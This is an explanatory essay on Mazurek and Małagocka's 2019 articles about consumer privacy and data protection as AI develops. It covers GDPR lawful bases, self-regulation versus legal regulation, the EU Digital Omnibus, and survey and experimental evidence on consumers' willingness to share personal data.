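# Grzegorz Mazurek and Karolina Małagocka on consumer privacy and data protection as AI develops

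## The two 2019 articles, their authors and their basic concepts

Grzegorz Mazurek and Karolina Małagocka are marketing scholars at Kozminski University, a business school in Warsaw. In 2019 they published two articles about the personal data that companies collect from consumers. In one they presented different approaches to artificial intelligence (AI) and tied the differences to how people understand privacy and how the law protects it. In the other they asked when and why consumers agree to give a company their data.

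Both articles came out in the second year of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), when marketing departments were trying out software that learns from customer records. Companies therefore had both commercial and legal reasons to care whether people would share their data, and on what terms.

### The authors and their articles

Mazurek joined Kozminski University's Department of Marketing in 2005 and became a full professor in 2020, according to the university's profile page *Prof. Grzegorz Mazurek*. He works on digital marketing, e-commerce and how organisations change when they adopt digital technology. He has been the university's rector since September 2020, and Kozminski University (2024) announced his re-election for a term ending in 2028. Małagocka is an assistant professor in the same department. Her doctoral dissertation dealt with online privacy and customers'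 tendency to give brands personal information, according to the university's page *PhD Karolina Małagocka*. By 2018 she had written about attitudes to data, targeted advertising and the value of private information to customers and companies. Judging by the titles on their publication lists, she has worked more than he has on the subject of the two joint articles.

The longer article, *Perception of privacy and data protection in the context of the development*, appeared in the December 2019 issue of the *Journal of Management Analytics* (volume 6, issue 4, pages 344–364). In it, Mazurek and Małagocka (2019) aim to present approaches to AI and show how they differ with the understanding of privacy, customers' growing concerns, data law and official strategy. They open the abstract by claiming that customers' perception of privacy and the principles of its legal protection "determine how the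 tech sector is operating" and shift the balance between economic winners and losers. But they note that some countries that lead in the newest technologies do not strongly favour flexible, business-friendly rules. They also suggest that self-regulation, in which companies or an industry set and enforce their own rules, may be essential to wider use of AI. The German library portal EconBiz includes EU countries and Community law among the article's subject headings, so European rules presumably take up a fair part of it.

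The other article is shorter, at nine pages in *Business Horizons* (volume 62, issue 6, pages 751–759), and its advice is for managers. In *What if you ask and they say yes?*, Mazurek and Małagocka (2019) describe situations in which consumers tend to disclose personal information and look for the factors that encourage them. They conclude that a company's success depends largely on transparency, the type of data and trust. The subtitle indicates their general argument, that consumers' willingness to disclose personal data "is stronger than you think".

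Both journals limit the full texts to subscribers, so what follows is based on the abstracts and on other researchers' accounts of the articles.

In their abstracts, Mazurek and Małagocka look at privacy largely from the company's side. In the *Business Horizons* abstract, they compare private information to fuel and treat it as a source of competitive advantage. That is a legitimate subject for a business journal, but it favors the manager's question of how to get customers to agree to share their data. Evidence on that question does not settle whether agreeing was wise, which customers might care about more.

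### Privacy, data protection and privacy concern

Scholars in law, philosophy, psychology and sociology disagree about what privacy is. In the consumer research discussed here, it most often means a person's control over who obtains information about them and how it is used. Małagocka defends a definition of this kind in *Prywatność po COVID-19* ("Privacy after COVID-19"), a later literature review in Polish. One of her arguments is that privacy covers more than secrecy. A customer who has told a shop her address no longer keeps it secret from the shop, but she can still have a say in who else learns it and can ask the shop to delete it. Another is that privacy is not an absolute right, so a workable definition has to leave room for weighing it against public safety or other people's interests.

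Małagocka quotes a philosophical version of this definition, privacy as a certain kind of control over certain matters, and calls it rather imprecise. People's formal control over their data can also differ from the control they actually have. Her example is smart home devices, many of which send data to the manufacturer automatically, with little or no input from the owner, and many manufacturers write privacy policies so vague that owners cannot work out what happens to the data. Her review also describes privacy as freedom from surveillance and as the right to bodily autonomy, and neither can be fully explained as control over data.

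Data protection is a narrower concept, meaning the legal rules on how organisations may collect, store and use personal data. These rules bind a company regardless of how its customers feel, and they depend on where the customers live. The United States, as Małagocka notes, has no federal law specifically on consumer privacy, while the EU has one regulation for all its member states.

Privacy concern is a consumer's worry about how companies collect, use or pass on personal data. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how worried they are.

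A hypothetical grocery shop's loyalty card illustrates the difference between data protection, privacy concern and loss of privacy. The shop explains in plain language that it will record purchases and use them for personal offers, asks for consent, and deletes the record of anyone who leaves the scheme. A year after signing up, one customer separates from her partner and starts shopping for one. Within a few weeks the shop sends her coupons for single-portion dinners. The shop has followed the rules, so it has met its data protection obligations. She is still uneasy, and that unease is privacy concern. It is harder to say whether she has lost privacy. She knowingly shared her purchase records and can leave the scheme at any time, but she never told the shop about the separation and did not expect it to draw the inference.

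Conversely, a second shop could sell its customer records to a data broker without telling anyone. Its customers would lose control of their information and the shop would be breaking the law, but the customers would not worry because they would not know about the sale. Low concern in a survey is therefore poor evidence that companies treat data well.

Consumers' unease about privacy also hurts businesses that obey the law. In their work on how customers respond to requests for personal data, Malheiros, Preibusch and Sasse point out that people who see no advantage in answering truthfully may walk away, leave fields blank or make something up. The business then loses a sale or collects incomplete or false data. Complying with data protection law does not prevent this, which is one reason marketing scholars study privacy concern separately from the law.

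### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, requires a company to have one of six lawful bases for processing personal data. These include consent, the need to carry out a contract with the person, a legal obligation, and the company's own legitimate interests where the person's interests do not override them. A grocer, for example, does not need consent to keep an address while it delivers an order. If a company relies on consent, the person may withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A company must also specify its purpose when it collects personal data and may not later process the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. A shop that collected addresses for deliveries and now wants to train a pricing model on them must check whether the new use is compatible with the original purpose.

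In summarizing the regulation, Małagocka mentions explicit consent but no other lawful basis for using personal data. She also lists the duty to disclose breaches, the rights to see, correct and delete one's data, and fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. Leaving out the other lawful bases is a common simplification. It matters for the *Business Horizons* question because a good deal of customer data in Europe is used lawfully without consent, and research on willingness to disclose is less relevant to that data.

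### What a review can and cannot show

The abstract of the *Journal of Management Analytics* article describes a review rather than a survey, although the word "perception" in the title could suggest otherwise. Mazurek and Małagocka say they will present approaches to AI and analyse how it affects relations between customers and companies. The abstract mentions no respondents, questionnaire or figures for different countries, so a measurement of what consumers feel would have to come from another source.

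In their *Business Horizons* article, Mazurek and Małagocka draw on "empirical studies and examples of market activities". They do not say in the abstract who ran the studies or how many people took part, and the wording suggests a review of existing research more than a new experiment.

This kind of work can be useful. A reviewer who compares several governments' AI strategies can establish that one relies on binding law and another on companies' own codes, and other people can check this in the documents. A reviewer can also find a counterexample to a rule of thumb without running a survey. If even one country leads in AI without favouring light regulation, then light regulation is not a precondition for leading.

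Mazurek and Małagocka write that perception and regulation "determine" how the tech sector operates, but a comparison of countries cannot establish causation. Countries with different privacy laws also differ in the size of their home market, the supply of investment and the number of engineers they train, and a handful of cases is too few to separate these influences. Better evidence would come from a change in the law that affected some companies but not similar ones, with figures from before and after.

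The *Business Horizons* article also has a selection problem. Companies like to talk about campaigns in which customers shared their data, while those whose requests failed mostly keep quiet. Market examples can show that consumers sometimes agree, and what the request looked like when they did, but not how often they agree. They also cannot show that trust or transparency made the difference, since a company with a trusted brand may also have offered a bigger discount. To test transparency, a researcher would put the same request to two randomly chosen groups and explain the purpose of the data to only one of them. Some of the studies behind the article may well have done this, so the strength of each claim depends on the particular study. The three factors together organise such findings for managers. Reviewers can also decide in advance which studies to include and pool the results statistically,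 but neither abstract mentions such a procedure.

### What AI meant in marketing in 2019

Mazurek had published another article on AI that June, *Marketing and Artificial Intelligence* (Jarek and Mazurek, 2019), with his Kozminski colleague Krystyna Jarek. It gives a good picture of the technology that the privacy articles were about. Jarek and Mazurek examined which kinds of AI companies used in marketing and what this implied for marketing managers. They searched three trade portals (Marketing Week, Adweek and WARC) for examples from anywhere in the world, then checked each against the company's website or a press release. Of the 35 entries in their table, 13 are decision-making systems, 10 involve images, 7 involve text, 3 are robots or autonomous vehicles and 2 are voice assistants.

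Jarek and Mazurek meant narrow AI, or systems that carry out tasks in a defined area, and most systems on the list had one fairly specific job. Amazon and Netflix recommended products. A virtual assistant in the mobile app of ING Bank Śląski, a Polish bank, answered clients' questions and told them where to find a cash machine. KFC let customers pay by face recognition. The Spanish bank BBVA identified clients before a video consultation by comparing the video image with a photograph they had supplied earlier. Two online shops, iperfumy.pl and kontigo.pl, adjusted prices for each visitor based on their shopping record, the websites they had visited or their mobile phone. Toyota and its advertising agency came closest to what people now call generative AI. Computers drafted advertising texts, a human team approved the final versions, and the campaign produced almost a thousand advertisements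 tailored to the profiles of Facebook users.

Much of this used personal data, some of it intimate. The savings app Plum analysed a user's bank balance, receipts and spending habits. One eBay programme analysed a shopper's face and emotions to suggest a Christmas present. Adidas and the software company Salesforce gathered a customer's emails, phone calls, website visits and social media contacts in one place.

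Jarek and Mazurek concluded that companies were mostly still experimenting, with one-off projects at the operational level. The effects on consumers they list are all advantages: quicker and more convenient shopping, personalised products and services, pleasant surprises from brands, and less regret after a purchase because customers could try the product virtually first. Personalised pricing appears in a separate table, as a tool of price management. They do not discuss the fact that it will lead shops to charge some people more than others for the same product.

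Jarek and Mazurek do not mention privacy, consent or the GDPR, although several of their examples came from companies serving Polish customers, whom the regulation had protected for a year. The GDPR also gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify a person, which BBVA's face comparison relied on. In the introduction they promise a final part on opportunities and risks, but the only risks they mention are the company's own, namely the cost of developing new ideas and the uncertainty about whether those ideas will pay off. Their method probably explains part of this. Trade portals tend to report launches, and Jarek and Mazurek checked those reports against the companies' own publicity, where customer complaints would rarely appear.

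## Self-regulation and legal regulation of AI

Privacy law is central to the *Journal of Management Analytics* article, though Jarek and Mazurek left it out of their survey of AI in marketing. Mazurek and Małagocka claim in the article that customers' views of privacy and the law protecting it affect who makes money. If so, a government that wants a successful technology sector has a reason to keep its rules flexible and friendly to business. They think AI clearly shows that not every leading country does this. They then turn to self-regulation, which "may be seen as an essential factor" in wider use of AI.

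In the abstract, Mazurek and Małagocka name no countries and don't say who sees self-regulation this way or whether they themselves agree. Their stated purpose is to present approaches to AI, so the safest reading is that they describe self-regulation with some sympathy but do not recommend it.

The claim about self-regulation is in tension with the claim about leading countries, since a country that leads in AI under strict rules suggests that AI can spread without self-regulation. Mazurek and Małagocka could answer that leading in AI research is different from getting shops and banks to use AI, or that a country with strict laws may still leave most everyday decisions to companies. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the claim about self-regulation much weaker than the word "essential" suggests.

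### Points that later researchers take from the article

Kronemann, Kizgin and colleagues (2023), in *How AI encourages consumers to share their secrets*, cite the article for the point that AI makes the owners of the technology better able to collect, analyse, combine and control consumer data, which is one reason some people may not welcome AI. They also cite it for the claim that AI's success depends on data, so the free flow of data is critical, and for a description of the GDPR, whose main purpose is to strengthen the individual by making informed consent mandatory and letting people withdraw it. Each citation is a sentence or less, so it gives little idea of how much weight the point carries in the original.

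The point about combining data is a good one. Suppose a customer lets a pharmacy record her purchases and a phone app record her location. Neither record reveals much on its own, but a company that has both may be able to work out that she is seriously ill, which she told neither the pharmacy nor the app. She agreed to let each of them collect data, but nobody asked her about the inference.

The fuel comparison is less convincing, because burning fuel uses it up, whereas any number of companies can use the same customer record. More importantly, needing a lot of data doesn't mean needing data to flow freely. Even if the law stops all trade in data between companies, a platform with hundreds of millions of users can train its models on its own records, though its smaller competitors cannot.

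Describing consent as "mandatory" under the GDPR leaves out the other lawful bases for processing personal data. EU governments now want to write one of these bases into the law specifically for AI.

### What the GDPR cost companies

There is good evidence that a privacy law can shift market share between firms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising.

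This fits what Mazurek and Małagocka say about winners and losers, though Google and Facebook are probably not the winners most GDPR supporters had hoped for. It is not evidence about customers' perceptions, because the websites were reacting to a legal deadline and the researchers counted suppliers without asking visitors for their views.

Investors also reacted to the GDPR. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. Relative to American deals, the weekly number of EU deals fell by about 18% and the average amount raised per deal by about 40%. This comparison helps separate the law's effect from worldwide swings in investment. But the data cover only a few months after the change, when some investors may have been waiting to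 see how strictly regulators would enforce the law.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied a longer period, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that about a third of the available apps left the store because of the GDPR, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model of the app market, they estimated that the regulation reduced both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

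That is a large loss, and defenders of strict rules should take it seriously. But the estimate leaves out what the extra privacy was worth to users, and some of the missing apps may have depended on data they should never have collected. The before-and-after comparison is also weaker than the one with American deals, because most apps are available everywhere and the European rules affected all but a few. Both studies cover apps and start-ups in general, years before chatbots became common, so their numbers are weak evidence about AI companies today.

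### Whether regulation makes people readier to use AI

Supporters of regulation often reply that people will use AI widely only if they trust it, and that law can create this trust. If so, companies would recover some of their compliance costs.

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. While 66% said they used AI regularly, only 46% were willing to trust it. So many people use AI without trusting it, which counts against the idea that people have to trust AI before they adopt it.

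Polish consumers seem to behave similarly. Wierzchowska-Dziawgo (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Rights*, cites a company study in which 61% of Poles using digital services, such as online shops' apps, feared that the information they provided could contribute to identity theft. They used the services despite this fear, though the figure does not measure demand for regulation.

Trust probably matters more when the stakes are higher. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe loses little if the answer is bad, but might still refuse to let a bank's software decide on a mortgage. Wierzchowska-Dziawgo describes a 2019 case in which customers of the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs, noticed that its algorithm seemed to give men much higher credit limits than women in a similar financial position. One man reported a limit 20 times his wife's, although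 they shared their property. New York's financial regulator investigated and concluded that there had been no sex discrimination.

Few of the angry customers would have believed Apple and Goldman Sachs if the companies had investigated and cleared themselves. An outside regulator could clear them credibly, but it did so under ordinary anti-discrimination law, so the case supports having a regulator more than it supports having a special law for AI.

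### How far companies can regulate themselves

Self-regulation has the advantages that engineers know their own systems better than legislators do and that a company can change an internal rule in a week. But a company can also drop its own rule when following it becomes expensive, and one that refrains from using profitable data may lose business to competitors that use it, whereas a law binds those competitors too.

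The biggest platforms are an exception, because they can impose rules on everyone who sells through them. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, although no law obliged it to do so. In February 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, said the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Judged by its effect on a single company, Apple's rule was stricter than a lot of privacy law.

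But Apple also sells advertising. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined it €150 million over how it had introduced the permission request. The authority found the method neither necessary nor proportionate to the aim of protecting personal data, though it did not object to the aim itself. Apple's rule gave users a choice they had lacked, but a public authority still had to check whether Apple had applied it fairly.

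### The law in 2019 and in 2026

When the article appeared, AI governance consisted mostly of strategies and ethical principles. Angela Daly and seven colleagues surveyed these by country in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), covering the EU, China, the United States, India and Australia, among others. In a later revision, *AI Governance and Ethics*, Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues found that such initiatives were most developed in China and the EU, and that the United States was catching up. This fits the claim that technological leaders do not all favour light rules, although a government can publish many principles without restraining anyone.

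The United States comes closest to the self-regulation that Mazurek and Małagocka describe. In a 2020 thesis, Grassi called its AI strategy "self-regulating", and an executive order of February 2019 aimed to maintain American leadership in AI. There is still no federal AI statute. Krzysztofek, in *Regulacje ochrony danych osobowych i sztucznej inteligencji w największych gospodarkach świata* ("Regulation of personal data protection and AI in the world's largest economies"), describes separate rules for particular sectors and laws passed by individual states. Since 2020, Californians have been able to tell companies not to sell their data. From January 2027, businesses there that leave important decisions, such as those on loans or jobs, to automated systems will have to notify people and in many cases let them opt out. Another Californian law, SB 53, combines self-regulation with legal regulation.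 Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have had to publish their own safety frameworks, and the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. However, SB 53 targets catastrophic risks and does little for consumer privacy.

In 2019, China had a cybersecurity law but no general law on personal data. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is stricter on companies than the GDPR on some points. Unlike the GDPR, it does not let a company use data without consent on the basis of its own legitimate interests. It also bars companies from using automated decisions to charge some customers unreasonably different prices. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI to the public have also needed consent or another legal basis to train on personal information. State agencies face much looser limits. The country's internet registry, CNNIC, counted 515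 million users of generative AI by June 2025. That number is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-regulation is essential to wide use, unless enforcement is so loose that companies in practice regulate themselves.

The GDPR was already in force in 2019, and the EU has since added the AI Act, its general law on AI. The Act bans social scoring, for example, and consumers who suspect a breach can complain to a supervisory authority. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of tasks) and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Under a separate directive, sellers must tell consumers when an automated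 system has personalised a price, which would apply to the two online perfume and cosmetics shops on Jarek and Mazurek's list if they still price that way. But in May 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the deadlines for high-risk uses of AI, including those in employment and education, as SCL reported in *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The postponement has been in force since July, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*.

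### The EU's plan for AI training without consent

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their own version in the Council. It includes a new article that would let companies use personal data to develop or run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Many developers already do this, Cornelißen notes, but its legality has been disputed, and the article would write it into law. People would keep a right to object, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"). Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council before any of this can become law.

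For consumers, consent and a right to object differ mainly in what happens if they do nothing. When a company needs consent, the data of a customer who ignores the request stay out of the training set, but if she only has a right to object, the company can use them. To keep them out, she has to learn about the training, find the objection form and send it, preferably before the training starts, because removing one person's data from a finished model is difficult. The new article would therefore weaken the kind of control that Kronemann and colleagues, citing Mazurek and Małagocka, treat as the GDPR's main purpose.

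It would also bring some self-regulation into the law. A company relying on legitimate interests first decides for itself whether its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. A regulator may disagree later, but usually the company's judgement is the only one made.

The member states did reject a more radical change. The Commission had proposed that pseudonymised data (data with names and other direct identifiers replaced) should no longer count as personal for a company that could not re-identify people, according to the European Parliament's summary, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The GDPR would not have covered that company's use of the data. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating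 stance*. The Council kept the existing definition. It also added safeguards to an exception that would allow sensitive data in AI systems, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

The article on AI training remains contentious. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* summarises the joint opinion of February 2026, in which Europe's data protection authorities saw no need for the article and asked for a clear right to object and more transparency if it stayed in. Rudl writes that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole, and that Germany had wanted, among other things, an assessment of the effects beforehand. The campaign group noyb (2026), in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans*, said the change created massive loopholes for AI. Companies,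 by contrast, thought the EU was deregulating too slowly, as Stan (2026) reported in July in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*.

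## Willingness to disclose personal data

In their *Business Horizons* article, Mazurek and Małagocka tell managers that more consumers will consent to sharing personal data than managers expect. This combines two claims, that consumers often hand over data when the request is right and that companies underestimate this. To test the second, a researcher would have to ask managers how many customers will agree and compare their estimates with what customers do. The surveys and experiments described here involved consumers, not managers, so they bear only on the first claim.

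### The three Ts

*The three Ts of handling consumer data* (2020), a one-page summary in the business magazine *strategy+business*, gives the fullest openly available account of Mazurek and Małagocka's advice. The more consumers trust a firm, the less they worry about giving it data, so Mazurek and Małagocka want firms to treat trust as an essential asset. Transparency means telling customers in plain, friendly language why the company wants the data, what it will do with them and whether third parties are involved. On type of data, they advise companies to ask only for data relevant to the transaction, and warn that people in the US and the EU are particularly guarded about identifying information.

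The three factors should raise disclosure in different ways. Someone who trusts a shop thinks misuse is unlikely. A clear explanation saves her from guessing why the shop wants her data, and a relevant question hardly needs explaining. But transparency can also reduce disclosure. A company that admits to selling its customer list will probably collect fewer addresses than one that sells it quietly, so honesty helps only if the truth is fairly reassuring. Customers can also be wrong to trust a company.

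Mazurek and Małagocka also aim to show managers how rewards work, although rewards are not one of the Ts. A discount gives the customer a definite, immediate benefit to weigh against a vague, distant risk.

They also stress contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information. A patient expects her doctor to send her test results to a specialist but not to her employer. So a company has to ask where data came from and where they are going, as well as whether they are sensitive.

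### A shop that asks for more

According to strategy+business, most people readily give their address when they buy something online, but would balk at a form asking for shopping preferences or detailed demographic information.

When an online furniture shop asks for a delivery address, the data is relevant to the purchase and the purpose is obvious. The customer only has to trust the shop not to pass the address on. If the shop also asks for her age, income and household size, which it doesn't need to deliver a sofa, it has to give a reason, such as suggesting furniture to suit her budget, and she has to believe it. A €10 voucher would probably get more customers to fill in the form, but their answers might not be true.

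A year later the shop uses the addresses and the forms to train a recommendation system. (This step extends the example beyond the advice that strategy+business reports.) The shop already has the data, so the customer gets no chance to refuse unless it asks again. She gave her address for delivery, but it now helps a model estimate what people in her street can afford, and the shop may show her more expensive sofas first. By the standard of contextual integrity, this is a new flow of information that her earlier agreement doesn't cover. A transparent shop would tell customers before the training starts and let them keep their data out.

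Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Neglect to Resignation*, describe a similar experience among smartphone users in China. They followed 31 people through four rounds of interviews between 2014 and 2023, with 25 taking part in the last round. At first the participants thought apps needed access to their contacts, photos or location to work. After noticing targeted advertising, and later AI systems drawing conclusions about them, they came to see the same permissions as a source of data for profiling. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own social networks, so the study can't show how common this is. Still, a person can agree in 2014 and object in 2023 without caring more about privacy, because they have learned what they agreed to.

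### Where the 75 percent comes from

The strategy+business summary reports that in a 2015 survey in the US, the UK, Canada, France and India, 75% of respondents were willing to give a company personal details in return for a product or service they valued, and that trust in the brand made them even more willing.

The summary does not name the survey, but the year, countries and topic match those of the survey in Quint and Rogers's *What Is the Future of Data Sharing?* (2015), a report from Columbia Business School and Aimia, a company that runs loyalty programmes. Their online survey ran from 3 to 11 February 2015 and had 8,160 adult respondents: 2,111 in Canada, 2,036 in the UK, 2,004 in the US, 1,007 in France and 1,002 in India. The samples closely matched each country's adult population, except in India, where respondents were somewhat younger and richer.

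Quint and Rogers themselves make a different claim, that over 75% of people are *more* willing to share data with a brand they trust. This comparison doesn't show how many would share in the first place. Respondents named a company they had trusted for at least a year, then said whether that relationship made them "much more likely", "somewhat more likely" or "no more likely" to share each item they had already said they would share. Between 78% and 85%, depending on the item, chose one of the first two answers. Trust had less effect on items people had said they were unlikely to share, with figures ranging from 70% for a name down to 28% for access to a social network account. These results are some evidence that trust matters, but they rely on people's own accounts of what influences them, and respondents could not answer "less likely".

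The report also found that, leaving out cases where respondents thought the data were required, 65% were willing to share their name or email address, 45% their home address, 26% their purchase history and 14% access to a social network account. Quint and Rogers say elsewhere that more than 70% "will consider sharing" their most sensitive details even when they don't have to. No item reaches 70% if only willing respondents are counted, so this figure seems to include people who answered "not likely to share". For example, 35% were willing to share their mobile phone number and another 38% were not likely to.

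Far more people would share their home address than their purchase history, even though some 58% of respondents ranked the address among their three most sensitive pieces of data, against 17% for purchase history. Sensitivity alone can't explain that. People are used to giving shops an address, and contextual integrity would predict that this habit matters. The result fits less well with the warning that consumers are especially guarded about identifying information.

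Rewards worked best for data that mattered little. For a company's reward points, 80% of respondents would give at least one of five optional items, but often this was just an email address. Averaged over ten kinds of offer, 54% of Americans would give their email address and only 11% their household income. Overall, 34% of respondents were happy to share data for relevant offers. GfK's *More people firmly agree with sharing personal data, in return for rewards* (2017) reports similar results from 17 countries, where 27% of internet users strongly agreed that they would trade data such as health or financial records for benefits, and 19% were firmly unwilling. The Pew Research Center (2016) asked Americans about six such trades. A substantial majority found at least one potentially acceptable, but many said it depended on the circumstances, their trust in the collector and what would happen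 to the data afterwards.

### What happens when the request changes

A better test is to change one part of the request at a time. Ackermann, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *Willingness to share data*, did this with 20,508 people in Switzerland. Each participant answered yes or no to a company's request for data in ten short scenarios. The researchers varied the industry, the type of data, the purpose, the reward and whether the person would stay anonymous, producing 1,600 combinations.

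Participants agreed to share their data in about 19% of cases. The type of data mattered most. The odds of agreement were 9.5 times higher for data on how people pay than for their conversations, such as those in a chat room. Anonymity multiplied the odds by about 2.5. The best reward multiplied them by 1.8 compared with the worst, but rewards made almost no difference for conversations. People were also more willing to give a company data that matched its business, such as fitness data to a health insurer or purchase data to a retailer.

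These results strongly support the claim that the type of data matters, and they strongly support contextual integrity too. The evidence on the other two Ts is thinner. Participants were least willing to share when the company might pass their data to third parties, so purpose matters. But every scenario stated the purpose equally plainly, so the experiment could not show whether a clear explanation beats a vague one. The researchers also did not measure trust in particular companies. The 19% is a rough guide at best, because few of the more than 300,000 people invited took part and their decisions were hypothetical. Ackermann and colleagues think people share more in real life than participants said they would.

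Poles were even less willing to let their bank analyse their social media. Piotrowski's *Privacy frontiers in customers' relations with banks* (2023) used an October 2020 telephone survey of 911 people aged 18 to 65, representative of Polish society by gender, age and place of residence. Only 4.3% said they would let their bank analyse what they had posted on a public profile, while 88.1% said they would not. An offer of 500 złoty (about €105) raised agreement to 11%.

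About 73% of respondents thought it unethical for a bank to gather information about consumers from their posts, even though anyone could already read them. People had written the posts for friends or for the public, while a bank might use them to judge a loan application. Respondents also distinguished between uses of data the bank already held. When an AI system found from a customer's transactions that he often travelled and offered him a good exchange rate, 56% considered it ethical, but 73% considered it unethical for the system to refuse him a loan because he often bought alcohol.

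Piotrowski also used a statistical model to find which answers correlated with willingness to share. Accepting the 500 złoty was the strongest predictor, and Piotrowski treats this as confirmation that money raises acceptance. But the two questions are nearly identical, so the same people would tend to say yes to both even if the money had no effect. The rise from 4.3% to 11% is better evidence, though the effect is small for a fairly large sum.

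The model offers modest support for transparency. Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether banks explain their data rules concisely and understandably, and each point higher was associated with about 30% higher odds of a more willing answer. But people who like their bank may both rate its explanations more favorably and be more willing to share data. The support on type of data is indirect because Piotrowski asked about only one type, and the survey did not measure trust directly.

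Americans can be far more willing to part with the same kind of data. In an experiment with 1,250 US participants, reported in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025), over 62% were willing to sell their data from the social network X. Part of the gap may be because a stranger who buys posts is less threatening than a bank that decides on your mortgage, although the country and the terms of the sale differed too. A tool that removed sensitive data beforehand made no significant difference, which doesn't fit well with a simple version of the advice about types of data. Participants' concerns included who would use the data (66%) and for what purpose (64%), which have more to do with trust and transparency than with the type of data.

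### Whether a yes is consent

People say they are concerned about privacy yet give away personal data, a gap researchers call the privacy paradox. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, recounts an experiment in which nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. Williams and Nurse (2018), in *Optional Data Disclosure and the Online Privacy Paradox*, surveyed people in person in UK cities and made some questions optional. Over 99% gave away private data needlessly, even those who described themselves as private.

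Customers' worries about privacy may be real even when they don't act on them, because many may have given up. Meng and colleagues describe digital resignation as wanting control over what companies know about you but feeling unable to get it. Quint and Rogers classed 23% of their survey respondents as "Resigned", a group Columbia Business School describes as disliking data sharing but doing nothing to avoid it. *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026) cites Draper and Turow's argument that firms cultivate helplessness through complicated policies, superficial controls and an emphasis on convenience.

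People may also not understand what they are agreeing to. Cofone cites a Pew survey in which 67% of American adults said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data, and argues that people who seem inconsistent are reacting sensibly to uncertainty. To test this, Cofone offered 357 Americans either a $7 Starbucks voucher, if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher with nothing published. They could decide at once or wait a week for more information. People who lack information should be willing to pay to wait, whereas those who fear temptation should pay to lock in the private option early. When neither choice cost anything, 22% waited. When waiting cost a dollar, 14% still waited. When deciding at once cost a dollar, 61% waited and 10% still chose the private voucher immediately.

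Cofone concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation. That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The 14% and 10% represent just 17 and 12 people, and many of the 61% may have waited because waiting now paid a dollar more.

The third objection is that people often have no practical alternative. *From Utility to Capability* (2022) makes this argument about online services with obscure terms, and some of the people interviewed for *Towards democratic data agency* (2025) had accepted that they had to share data to go online. But a lack of alternatives doesn't explain every disclosure. Cofone describes an experiment in which participants could buy from either of two shops that differed only in price and in how much sensitive data they requested. Participants tended to choose the cheaper shop, and showed no preference when prices were equal. In Cofone's own experiment,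 53% of those who could decide or wait at no cost immediately chose the $7 and the publicity, although they could have accepted $2 less to keep their name off the website. When the data are harmless and refusing is easy, a small reward is enough to persuade many people to disclose them, much as Mazurek and Małagocka say.

Mazurek and Małagocka also answer the objection about understanding well. They advise companies to explain in plain language how they will use data and to ask only for what is relevant. A company that does this will get better-informed agreement than one that hides its terms in legalese. Cofone also recommends transparency, but wants people to be able to take their data back when they learn more. The furniture shop's customer would need that too, because however clearly the shop worded its request at checkout, it could not have told her about a system it had not yet thought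 of building.

The advice helps much less when people are resigned to sharing their data or have no alternative. According to strategy+business, firms that ignore the three Ts risk losing customers to competitors. That risk might sway a furniture shop, but it is much weaker for a messaging app that all of a customer's friends and colleagues use. Such a company can get consent without being transparent, selective or trusted.

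## Privacy concern about AI in later research

In March 2025 the economics catalogue EconPapers listed 11 citations of Mazurek and Małagocka's article in the *Journal of Management Analytics* and four of their article in *Business Horizons*. The true totals are probably much higher, because EconPapers misses most citations from outside economics, and a lot of research on AI and privacy appears in computing and marketing journals. Exaly, a citation index that covers more fields, had counted 49 citations of the first article by May 2024.

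### What later researchers cite the article for

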